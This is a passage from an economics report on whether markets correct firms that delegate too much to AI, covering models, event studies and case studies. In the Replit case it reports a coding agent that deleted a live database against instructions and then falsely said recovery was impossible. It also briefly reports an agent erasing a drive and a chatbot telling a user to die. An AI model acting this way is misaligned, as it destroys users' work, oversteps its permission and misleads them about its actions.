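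In a second paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues went further and found that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to dominate a market. The probability that they end up with a high share of all wealth is close to one, even though they take too much risk.

Both results have weaknesses. De Long and colleagues pointed out in their 1990 paper that high average earnings do not guarantee survival, because a strategy can make a few people very rich and leave almost everyone else who follows it poor. Blume and Easley object that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so its traders are not really trading with each other. If rash traders came to hold most of the wealth in a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders might profit from those mistakes.

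Sandroni showed in 2000 that Friedman's intuition holds in one kind of market: among equally patient traders, the ones with accurate beliefs eventually own everything. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result. The result requires a complete market, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event. In such a market, a firm that was certain its AI would never fail would sell, for almost nothing, a promise to pay a fortune if it did. More realistic people would buy the promise and collect the firm's money when the AI failed.

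Nobody can buy such promises about most AI errors. An investor can bet against a listed company by selling its shares short (borrowing them to sell now, in the hope of buying them back for less), but would probably have to keep the bet going for many years before a rare error happened. Blume and Easley found that selection can fail in incomplete markets. Optimists may push up an asset's price so far that well-informed people sensibly save less and spend more, and so lose out in the long run.

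Driving out people who misjudge risk may not end their influence. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that such traders can still move prices considerably when they have almost no wealth left. A later paper by Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that survival depends on how large a trader's forecasting errors are compared with differences in attitudes to risk, so accurate beliefs are not always enough to survive.

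These are models of investors, and firms differ from investors in ways that could help or hurt careful firms. According to Blume and Easley's survey, *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) found that firms need not maximise profit to survive. A firm that does the best it can for its owners pays out much of its earnings as dividends, which limits its reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoarded cash would be more likely to survive. In the very long run this should favour caution, but owners who have already collected years of dividends from an over-automated firm may not mind much if it fails.

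The replies to De Long and colleagues seem right that markets have some tendency to penalise bad judgement about risk, but they give little reason to expect this to happen soon. Their results describe where wealth ends up after an unlimited time. With a 1% chance of disaster each year, half of all over-delegating firms would still not have had one after 68 years.

### Managers may be gone before the loss arrives

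The person who decides to delegate is usually an employee, who may share in the savings at once but will bear only a small part of any disaster. Suppose a manager receives 2% of the $5 million yearly saving as a bonus, or $100,000, and would lose $1 million in future pay if the AI caused a $1 billion loss. At a 1% yearly chance, the manager's expected loss is $10,000 a year, a tenth of the bonus, while the owners' expected loss is $5 million a year after subtracting the saving. The manager would bear only a thousandth of the $1 billion loss, even though the firm pays for the whole error and s is therefore 1.

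A manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Owners can delay part of the bonus, or pay it in shares that the manager can't sell for several years. This would work well for errors that show up within a year or two. For the rare error, the disaster would happen within even a ten-year delay in only about one case in ten.

Owners may not insist on such terms, partly because many of them rely on managers too. Pension funds, for example, hire money managers to choose their shares. De Long and colleagues suggest that frequent performance reviews may lead these managers to care more about short-term than long-term results. A fund manager who worries about this quarter's returns has little reason to ask a company to give up savings to guard against something that will probably not happen this decade.

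Managers can also be too cautious, since they may get more blame for an AI's mistake than praise for its savings. Alchian noticed that imitation spares people from making decisions of their own, which look inexcusable if they turn out badly. A manager who automates a task and fails looks reckless while most firms still use people for it. Once most firms have automated it, that manager can point out that others did the same, and one who refuses to automate has to explain the higher costs. Fear of blame could therefore slow delegation at first and speed it up later.

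### Holding back before anything goes wrong

A firm that can foresee its losses doesn't need to suffer them first. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* shows how fear of break-ins could lead a firm to use a more capable AI system less widely than a weaker one. The firm in the model chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on defending it (d), and its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] · λαθ − d.

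θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well prepared the organization is to use it, and λ is how damaging a break-in would be. The first two terms are the gain from using AI, which levels off as the firm runs out of good uses. The fraction α / (α + d) is the chance that an attack succeeds, and λαθ is the damage if it does. The damage rises with capability because the model assumes that firms give more capable systems more access and authority before learning to control them.

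If break-ins were impossible, the firm would choose α = θ + μ. When it takes them into account and spends the best amount on defence, it chooses

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as λθ is greater than 1. A more capable system raises the first term, but it also raises the amount that the firm subtracts for security. When θ is less than λ, the subtraction grows faster, so better AI leads to less deployment.

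The paper illustrates this with IBM's 2024 average data breach costs of $9.77 million in healthcare and $3.48 million in retail. As capability rises from 0.5 to 2 on the model's scale, a healthcare firm cuts its deployment from 1.50 to 1.00, and it returns to its old level only when capability is well above 4. A retailer deploys more with each increase in capability. The healthcare and financial firms keep the weaker system when offered a choice between capability 0.5 and 2.

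These numbers have no direct meaning outside the model, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the best case for self-correction because nobody has to be harmed first. The mechanism depends on the firm knowing how likely a break-in is and what it would cost. Data breaches are common enough for IBM to publish an average cost for each industry, but no such average exists for the rare errors that competition is worst at correcting.

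The firm in the model also has no competitors. The paper acknowledges that rivals who adopt better AI might push a firm to do the same, even when the firm would be worth more with the old system. The paper also gives examples of how far a firm may over-deploy when others share the harm. In the finance example, outsiders lose as much from a break-in as the firm does, so s is 50%. The firm chooses a deployment of 1.84, but a regulator who could only limit deployment would allow 0.26. In the healthcare example, s is 40% and the regulator would allow none. The paper assumes these shares rather than measuring them.

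In the model, limiting what its AI can reach lets a firm deploy a better system more widely. Many firms have not done this. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed.

### What firms did after losing their own money

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018, planning to make small repairs and resell them within months. It relied heavily on algorithms to forecast prices, although people still inspected the homes. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. It closed the business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far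 harder to forecast than the company expected. The home-buying division lost about $881 million before tax that year.

Much of this loss was a transfer, as at Knight, because Zillow paid people more for their homes than the homes were worth. Zillow's shareholders bore most of the cost, although its employees lost their jobs too. The correction took a few months. Homes resell quickly enough to reveal a bad forecast, Zillow had bought too many for bad luck to explain the losses, and its advertising business kept the company in business.

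Zillow's rivals seem to have responded more to their own losses than to Zillow's. Opendoor, its main rival, kept buying homes after Zillow stopped, and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022. Redfin closed its home-buying business in November 2022, a year after Zillow. Opendoor could reasonably have believed that its forecasts were better than Zillow's, and the rising interest rates that hurt the housing market in 2022 would have hurt any company that owned thousands of homes.

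Commonwealth Bank of Australia corrected a smaller mistake even faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls its staff had to answer. The employees' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The overtime cost the bank money, so it might eventually have reversed them anyway, but the union probably made it act sooner.

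Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that concentrating on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one. Poor service is harder to notice than an unanswered phone, which may be why the correction took 15 months. Klarna kept the assistant for most of the work, so its rivals had little reason to stop automating. They might have learned to keep some staff, but it is hard to tell whether any did so because of Klarna.

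In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin had delegated the work and suffered the loss himself, but he had a large following and described the episode publicly as it happened. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

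Replit corrected the error very quickly. The error was obvious and easy to trace, and it did little lasting damage because Lemkin recovered his data. The correction did not prevent similar accidents elsewhere. In December 2025 a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that its agent had erased an entire drive when asked to clear a project's temporary files. Replit's new safeguard could not have helped, because it protected databases on Replit's own service, not files on a user's computer.

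## Do markets punish firms for harming outsiders?

Zillow, Klarna and Replit changed course because their mistakes cost them money or upset their own customers. A firm whose AI harms an outsider loses money only if a court or regulator makes it pay, or if its customers, lenders or staff care enough to react. Economists have estimated the size of this reaction from share price changes when news of misconduct comes out. Most studies find that firms lose far more than the official penalties when they wrong their customers or investors, but little or nothing beyond those penalties when they wrong anyone else.

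### How to measure a damaged reputation

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn in the future. If they think a scandal will drive customers away for years, the price should fall as soon as they hear about it. An event study measures that fall. Researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the stock market, then calculate how much of the movement around an announcement the market cannot explain. This is the abnormal return:

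abnormal return = R − (α + β · M)

R is the return on the company's shares that day and M is the return on a market index. α is the shares' usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly they follow the market.

Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises 0.5%, the shares should rise 0.6%. If they fall 1.4% instead, the abnormal return is −2%, or a loss of £20 million for a company worth £1 billion. Other news may have caused part of the fall, so researchers average over many companies and hope that unrelated news cancels out. They then subtract any fines and compensation, and the rest of the loss is the reputational penalty.

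The subtraction is difficult in the United States, where news of a case can emerge over several years. Investors may hear a rumour, then learn of an investigation, a settlement and finally a private lawsuit. The share price moves a little each time, partly because investors are guessing how large the penalty will be.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids most of these problems by studying Britain between 2001 and January 2011. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the financial regulator at the time, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholders almost never sued, so investors usually learned on the same day what the firm had done and what it would have to pay.

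### What British firms lost

Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed 28 because some news had come out earlier, seven because the regulator did not state the compensation, and eight because a change of ownership or other news could have affected the share price. For the remaining 40, they measured abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, and capped extreme values so that a few firms would not dominate the average.

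In 26 cases the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable mortgage policies or by telling shareholders bad news late. In the other 14 it had wronged third parties. Seven of these cases involved failures to report transactions properly, and four involved weak checks against money laundering.

| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
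|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |
| Range of two standard errors either way | −4.7% to +0.1% | −1.7% to +2.5% |

On these averages, a firm worth £1 billion that wronged customers or investors would make about £3 million in payments and lose another £23 million through damage to its reputation. If it wronged third parties, it would pay a fine of about £2 million, and its market value would not fall by even that much.

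In their summary, Armour and colleagues put reputational losses at nearly nine times the size of fines, but the multiple depends on which payments and cases one counts. Over all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine, but only about five times the fine and compensation together. For wrongs to customers and investors alone, it was about seven and a half times the fine and compensation together.

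The ranges in the last row, which follow from the paper's test statistics, are wide. The third-party result is compatible with a reputational loss of more than 1% of a firm's value, so it does not show that the true loss is zero. The difference between the two groups is better established. It was 2.8 percentage points in a simple comparison and 1.5 points after controlling for firm size, payment size, industry and whether the announcement came after the financial crisis began, and both differences were statistically significant. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had removed, bringing the total to 80, the average price change for the 23 third-party cases was still only +0.12%, and the fall for customer and investor cases shrank to 1.32%.

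The third-party wrongs may also have been too mild for investors to care about. A bank that files faulty transaction reports makes the regulator's work harder, but it is hard to identify anyone who suffers. The FSA did fine these firms a slightly larger share of their value than it fined the others, which suggests that it took the wrongs seriously. At least one case was closer to the harm at issue here. In 2006 the FSA fined Deutsche Bank £6.4 million, partly because the bank had traded shares in the truck maker Scania in a way that moved their price while other investors were deciding whether to buy. But 14 cases are too few to tell whether investors react to the worst harms to outsiders.

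Judging by the figures for customers, firms may lose more than the harm they cause. If compensation fairly measures that harm, the reputational loss alone was many times larger, and the internalized share s would be well above 1. But regulators miss some misconduct, so a firm's expected loss beforehand is smaller than its loss when caught.

### Crime and pollution in the United States

American studies show a similar difference with less tidy data. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, studied public companies accused of federal crimes. Reports that customers had left or suspended dealings, or that managers and employees had gone, were more common when the victims were customers, as in fraud, than when they were third parties, as in environmental crime. They were also more common when the share price had fallen significantly at the first news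 of the crime. These reports are useful because they concern people who had actually left, whereas share prices show only what investors expect. Newspapers may have been more likely to look for departing customers in fraud cases, which would exaggerate the difference.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) provides the best evidence on harm to outsiders. It covers 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it reported formal charges. These losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and firms that faced larger penalties lost more. Investors seem to have marked down the shares for the expected legal penalties, and little or nothing for damage to the firms' reputations.

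Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In newer data, they found that share prices fell less and that the average reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. Public concern about the environment had apparently not changed this.

Firms that deceived their own investors fared much worse. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that American companies that misstated their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal and regulatory penalties, which averaged $23.5 million. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Lost reputation accounted for $2.71 of the extra loss, and expected legal penalties for $0.36.

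### Why strangers count for less

Trading partners can punish a firm out of self-interest alone. A saver who hears that a bank sold unsuitable policies may move to another bank for fear of buying one, and a lender who finds that a company falsified its accounts will charge more interest or refuse to lend.

Customers of a polluting steelworks could punish it for harming its neighbours, but the pollution does not make the steel any worse. A customer who switches supplier in protest pays the whole cost of switching and, acting alone, barely affects the pollution. Some customers will switch anyway, but a firm can usually expect that most will not.

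By this reasoning, customers' reactions depend on what they can infer from a harm about how the firm will treat them, and only indirectly on who suffered it. Few savers would think a badly filed transaction report put their savings at risk. Customers can infer more from an AI error. If a hospital's AI system confuses two patients' records and sends a diagnosis to the wrong address, other patients have reason to worry, because the same system handles their records. This gives some reason to expect larger reputational penalties for AI errors than for pollution.

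Competition doesn't help when an AI system serves the customer well at someone else's expense. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications may be satisfied with the people it hires and never find out about the good candidates it rejected. Even if it finds out, it may prefer the cheaper process.

### Crashes, boycotts and resignations

Studies of air crashes offer some of the strongest evidence that markets discipline firms. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not significantly after other crashes. Part of the fall came from higher insurance premiums, and the rest was consistent with passengers trusting the airline less.

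Passengers are an airline's customers, so this result fits the pattern in the British data. Aircraft manufacturers are a harder case because they sell to airlines, and most of the people who die in a crash were never their customers. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in value after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits did not seem to explain the whole loss. The likely reason for the rest is that passengers avoid an aircraft they distrust, so airlines avoid buying it. An AI developer that sells to other businesses could lose sales in the same way if the people its system harms are those businesses' customers.

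A fall in the share price may not make anyone safer. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein agreed that airline shares move a great deal after accidents, but attributed this to investors who treat them as short-term holdings and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety. The economist Ian Savage points out that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of a flight, and argues that serious market failures remain. If passengers find it hard to reward an airline for keeping them safe, they seem unlikely to reward one for protecting people on the ground.

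Customers, staff and investors sometimes punish firms for harming outsiders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse American military drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Its engineers were expensive to replace, which gave them leverage that the people under the drones lacked. But the effect was not permanent. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

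In July 2020, more than 1,000 advertisers paused their spending on Facebook to protest against hate speech on the site. Facebook has millions of advertisers, and its revenue in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. The boycott embarrassed the company and may have influenced some of its policies, but it did not make hate speech unprofitable.

The clearest case involving AI is Cruise, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within weeks, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

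That was a severe penalty for harming one stranger, but passengers were not the main reason for it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise could hardly have kept its San Francisco customers after that, whatever they thought of the company. General Motors had also spent billions of dollars on a business with little revenue, so the accident may have hastened a decision GM would have made eventually.

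### How investors react to AI errors

Most of the evidence so far concerns misconduct, and an AI error often involves no dishonesty. Reputational penalties might be smaller for AI errors if customers forgive an honest mistake more easily than a fraud. They might be larger if customers think a firm can replace a dishonest manager more easily than it can fix a model nobody fully understands.

The share-price studies also cover only listed companies. Many AI developers and deployers are privately held, and public bodies have no shares. Even the people a public body serves have little power to punish it by leaving. For example, if a welfare agency's system wrongly refuses someone's claim, they cannot take it to a competing agency.

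Investors can react to AI errors. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures of chatbots and similar systems, includes an error that Google's Bard chatbot made in a 2023 promotional video. The error harmed almost nobody, but it contributed to a $100 billion fall in the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors were presumably worried that Google was falling behind in AI, which would have reduced its profits. A far more harmful error could reduce a company's value much less if it didn't affect future sales.

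Reputation damage was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of the failures in *RealHarm*. In about a fifth of those cases the consequences were severe, and often the firm took the system offline, as Microsoft did in 2016 with its chatbot Tay after it began posting racist messages. These figures are weak evidence that reputation works well, because public collections consist of failures that somebody noticed and reported, so bad publicity is almost guaranteed. *RealHarm* also counts negative coverage in major international media as a severe consequence, and a firm can receive such coverage without losing any customers. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases.

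Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal loss of 21.04% in an event study of AI incidents. That is about eight times the fall that Armour and colleagues found after wrongs to customers and investors. But the average comes from only five American firms, and one firm in serious trouble for other reasons could account for much of it, so it is not a reliable estimate of what a typical AI incident would cost a bank.

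Larger studies of AI face another difficulty, because news about one AI company often affects its rivals. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes a case in which bad news about the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its competitor AMD. If researchers compare Intel with an industry index that includes AMD, AMD's gain raises the index and makes Intel's loss look larger than it was. If the news instead makes investors doubt the whole industry, the index also falls, which hides part of Intel's loss.

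*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 articles from *The Wall Street Journal* to track news about four kinds of AI risk, and tests whether shares more exposed to each kind earn different average returns. Only misinformation, a harm that falls mostly on the public, gave consistent results. The paper attributes these results to news about AI policy and regulation. As with pollution, investors may have been responding to what governments might do rather than to the harm itself.

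Companies' warnings to investors also provide some evidence of which harms markets punish. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with 1,901 AI incidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

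Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the difference between harming users and harming outsiders. The company's Gemini chatbot told one user, a student, to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk behind the first incident but not the second. The news sites depended on Google for readers and had few alternatives.

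Companies have a legal reason to mention anything they expect to be costly, so their silence about harms to society suggests that they do not expect to pay much for them. However, the 2% figure does not prove that these harms cost companies nothing. Managers may overlook a risk that later proves expensive, or may not think of a change to search results as an AI risk. The categories also describe kinds of harm, not kinds of victim, and a system failure can hurt outsiders too.

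Allmendinger and colleagues also cite Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. A small fall could therefore mean either that investors don't care about the harm or that they had already allowed for it. Sorting AI incidents by who suffered the harm, as Armour and colleagues sorted fines, would be a better test of the central claim, but nobody seems to have done this yet. The agent incidents of 2026 could supply some of the cases.

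### Is reputation enough?

Jeffrey Depp argued in April 2026 that markets were already disciplining AI firms. His Truth on the Market article, *Too Much Order, Too Soon*, opposed a proposed "term sheet", a short non-binding agreement on AI policy between the White House and the industry. He cited Anthropic, which had imposed constraints on its latest model before releasing it. According to *AI Term Sheets, Big Players, and the Market Process of AI Governance*, a summary of the article, he reasoned that firms that fail to respond to problems lose customers, because AI firms have reputations to protect, their customers can often switch easily, and businesses increasingly want systems they can trust.

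This is plausible for harm to customers, and the studies of fines and fraud support it. Business customers may be especially effective at disciplining sellers, because they can test a system before buying it and write security requirements into the contract. But they negotiate mainly for themselves. A hospital buying a diagnostic system will ask what happens to patients, because patients can leave or sue, but a company buying software to write marketing e-mails has much less reason to ask what happens to the recipients. Corporate purchasing protects outsiders when the buyer would have to pay for their losses, which usually requires a law that makes the buyer liable.

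Anthropic's decision is also weak evidence about why developers hold back models. A developer may fear losing customers, but it may also fear regulation or lawsuits, or its managers may not want to hurt anyone. If it acts for one of the other reasons, we can't assume that a less scrupulous competitor would do the same.

Depp accepts that users may not understand the risks and that firms may not bear all the harm they cause. He argues that markets only have to do better than regulators, who know little about a quickly changing technology and may make today's mistakes hard to undo. The share-price studies can't settle that comparison because they don't measure whether regulators set penalties at the right level. They do give a reason to be careful about relying on reputation alone, since the American polluters lost about as much market value as the law made them pay and would have lost little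 without those penalties.

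## Why do competitors delegate earlier than they would jointly choose?

A firm that would pay for all the harm its AI causes may still delegate too early, because it can lose customers by waiting. In the earlier example, a firm that pays for all the harm waits, because the AI system would save it $5 million a year but cause $10 million of expected harm. Now suppose the firm has one rival with the same system. If only one of them delegates, the one that delegates takes $6 million a year of profit from the other. The table shows what the firm can expect each year.

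| | Rival waits | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $0 | −$6 million |
| Firm delegates | +$1 million | −$5 million |

The firm is $1 million better off delegating, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and neither takes business from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm loses $5 million a year that neither would have lost if both had waited.

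If r is the profit that a firm would lose to rivals by waiting, it delegates when

b + r > s · p · H.

The lost profit is a transfer from one firm to the other, so it gives society no reason to want earlier delegation. In the example, a firm that pays for all the harm will delegate only if r exceeds $5 million. If the firm expected to pay for 80% of the harm, the threshold would be $3 million. Rivalry therefore makes externalized harm worse, and it can cause premature delegation even when firms pay for all the harm they cause.

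The example leaves out what customers gain from early delegation and what firms could learn by waiting. Both can change the answer.

### When should a single firm wait?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how AI developers decide when to release a system. Much of its reasoning also applies to a bank or hospital deciding when to let a system act.

The model starts with one firm and two periods. The firm's system is either safe or unsafe, and the firm doesn't know which. If it deploys the system in the first period, it finds out. A safe system earns a profit in both periods, while an unsafe one causes a disaster straight away and the firm withdraws it. If the firm waits, it can test the system in the first period. The test never rejects a safe system, but it may miss an unsafe one.

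Suppose a safe system earns $100 million a period, an unsafe one would cost the firm $900 million, the test catches three-quarters of unsafe systems, and the firm values both periods equally. The model's formulas then imply that the firm deploys at once if the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 13%, tests first if it is between 13% and 31%, and never deploys if it is higher. If the test caught fewer than half of unsafe systems, it would not be worth waiting for, and the firm would either deploy at once or not at all.

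Society has more at stake on both sides. A disaster may hurt people whom the firm does not compensate, but customers also gain from a safe system. Economists call the amount by which a product's value to customers exceeds its price consumer surplus. Choi and colleagues show that the firm and society agree on timing when

external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

Liability is what the firm pays after a disaster, and external harm is the rest of the damage. Suppose the firm earns $100 million a period and its customers gain the same amount. A disaster does $1.8 billion of harm, and the firm pays half. External harm then equals liability, and customers' gain equals the firm's earnings, so both ratios are 1. The firm ignores half the harm and half the benefit, and the two omissions cancel out.

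If the firm had to pay the full $1.8 billion, it would deploy at once only when the risk was below 7%. Between 7% and 13%, it would wait even though deploying at once would be better for society. If it had to pay $360 million, a fifth of the harm, it would deploy at once at any risk up to 27%.

A firm and society therefore agree at an internalized share of s = 1 only if the firm keeps the whole benefit. Otherwise the best share is profit divided by the sum of profit and consumer surplus, which is 50% here. A hospital's system for finding cancers early may be worth far more to patients than the hospital earns from it, so a hospital that paid for every error might adopt it too late.

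The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but these may fall on different people. The system's benefits to others don't help a patient it misdiagnoses. Consumer surplus is also hard to measure, and firms have a reason to exaggerate it.

### Two firms may race, or wait for each other

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms deploy at the same time, they split the market, and each earns half the profit or pays half the liability. If one deploys first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market when the other joins. The two systems' risks may be correlated, for instance because both firms built on the same underlying model.

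The table applies the model's formulas to two cases. In both, a safe system earns $100 million a period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it $900 million, and a first mover keeps 70% of the market.

| | Accurate tests | Weaker tests, identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system is unsafe | 11% | 15% |
| Unsafe systems that tests catch | All | Three-quarters |
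| Correlation between the firms' risks | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each firm's expected profit if both wait | $46.9 million | $13.0 million |
| Each firm's expected profit if both deploy early | $41.9 million | $17.5 million |
| Expected profit from deploying early alone | $53.8 million | $9.5 million |
| Expected profit from waiting while the rival deploys | $30.1 million | $25.5 million |
| What the firms do | Both deploy early | Both wait |

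With accurate tests, the firms would do better by waiting. A firm that deploys early and alone has an 89% chance of earning $100 million in the first period and an 11% chance of losing $900 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. A test would have revealed everything the firm learns by deploying.

But there is an 84% chance that both systems are safe and the firms share the market. In that case, having 70% of the market instead of half is worth $20 million in the second period, so the expected gain from going first is about $17 million, more than the $10 million loss. Each firm therefore deploys early whatever the other does, and each earns $5 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

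Setting liability at the level that would be right for a single firm does not prevent the race. If customers gain as much as the firms earn and a disaster causes $1.8 billion in harm, early deployment leaves society $20 million worse off on average, even counting customers' gains from getting a safe system sooner.

The race requires a substantial first-mover advantage. In this case, both firms are certain to deploy early only if the first mover would keep more than about 62% of the market. Between 56% and 62%, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. If it expects its rival to deploy, it deploys too, because the two would then share the expected loss and neither would fall behind. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out. Below 56%, both firms wait.

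Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect this advantage in practice. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, a developer with better AI can use it to build the next version faster, and customers who have organised their work around one system find it hard to switch. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops helping.

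Most of these reasons apply to firms that develop AI. A bank that buys its model from the same supplier as its rivals can expect them to catch up quickly, so its advantage depends mainly on how reluctant its customers are to switch banks. This suggests that races are more likely between developers than between businesses that use their systems, although a business could still permanently lose customers to a rival that cut prices first.

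There is some anecdotal evidence of pressure to move early. Choi and colleagues quote Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma doesn't say in the passage how much of the pressure came from competitors. They also quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who said in 2023 that some people felt they needed generative AI for its own sake. That sounds more like following a fashion than making the careful calculation in the model, but it could lead to the same result.

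Correlated risks make a race more likely, because they raise the chance that both systems are safe and the firms have to share the market. The effect is small in this case. The market share that makes a race certain falls from about 63% when the risks are independent to 61% when they are identical.

#### Waiting for someone else to try it

Correlation can also make firms wait too long. In the right-hand column of the table, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, so either firm can learn everything it needs by watching the other. Tests are less reliable, which makes real-world experience more valuable. The firms would earn the most in total if at least one deployed early, but each would rather let the other take the risk. If its rival deploys, a firm expects $25.5 million from waiting and $17.5 million from deploying too. If its rival waits, it expects $13.0 million from waiting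 too and $9.5 million from deploying first. Both firms therefore wait, and each earns $4.5 million less than if both had deployed.

The firms have waited too long for their own good, but the delay may still benefit society. It would if a disaster did much more than $1 billion of harm in total and customers gained nothing from early deployment. Choi and colleagues show that when the potential harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society is best off if neither firm deploys early. The firms' reluctance to go first is then useful, even though each holds back to let someone else bear the risk.

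Which mistake is more likely depends on the risk as well as the first-mover advantage. In the version of the model that Choi and colleagues analyse most fully, as the risk increases, firms first race, then wait for each other, and finally reach a point where early deployment is not worthwhile even for the firms jointly. A larger first-mover advantage can turn waiting into a race, unless the risk is already very high. More accurate tests have no consistent effect, because they reduce the value of experimenting on the public but also give a firm less reason to wait, since it has less to learn from its rival.

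The model's weakest assumption is that an unsafe system always causes a disaster in its first period. A quiet first period therefore proves that the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more damage. But an unsafe system that rarely fails would usually get through the first period without a disaster, and the rival would be falsely reassured. Deploying such a system early is more dangerous and less informative than in the model. The model also fixes how safe each system is, so firms can't respond to competition by spending less or more on safety.

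### When the cost falls on rivals' sales

Firms in Choi and colleagues' race deploy early to win customers from each other. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes firms that automate too much because they share their customers. The AI in this model makes no mistakes, and the harm arises because laid-off workers can no longer afford what the firms sell. The incentive works the same way as in premature delegation, although this report uses that term only for cases where the harm comes from errors.

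Several identical firms each decide what share of their tasks to hand from workers to AI, starting with the easiest to integrate. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earns $50,000 with AI that does the same job for $15,000, saving $35,000. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $35,000. They would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales.

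If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that laid off the worker loses $2,500 of those sales and its rivals lose $15,000. Its internalized share of the lost sales is one-seventh, or 14%. Writing v for the saving per job, ℓ for the industry's lost sales, N for the number of firms and k for how quickly integration gets harder, the shares of tasks automated are:

each firm acting alone: (v − ℓ/N) / k

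all firms acting together: (v − ℓ) / k

With the paper's illustrative values, which match the proportions above, each of the seven firms automates 65% of its tasks. They would make the most profit if they all automated 35%.

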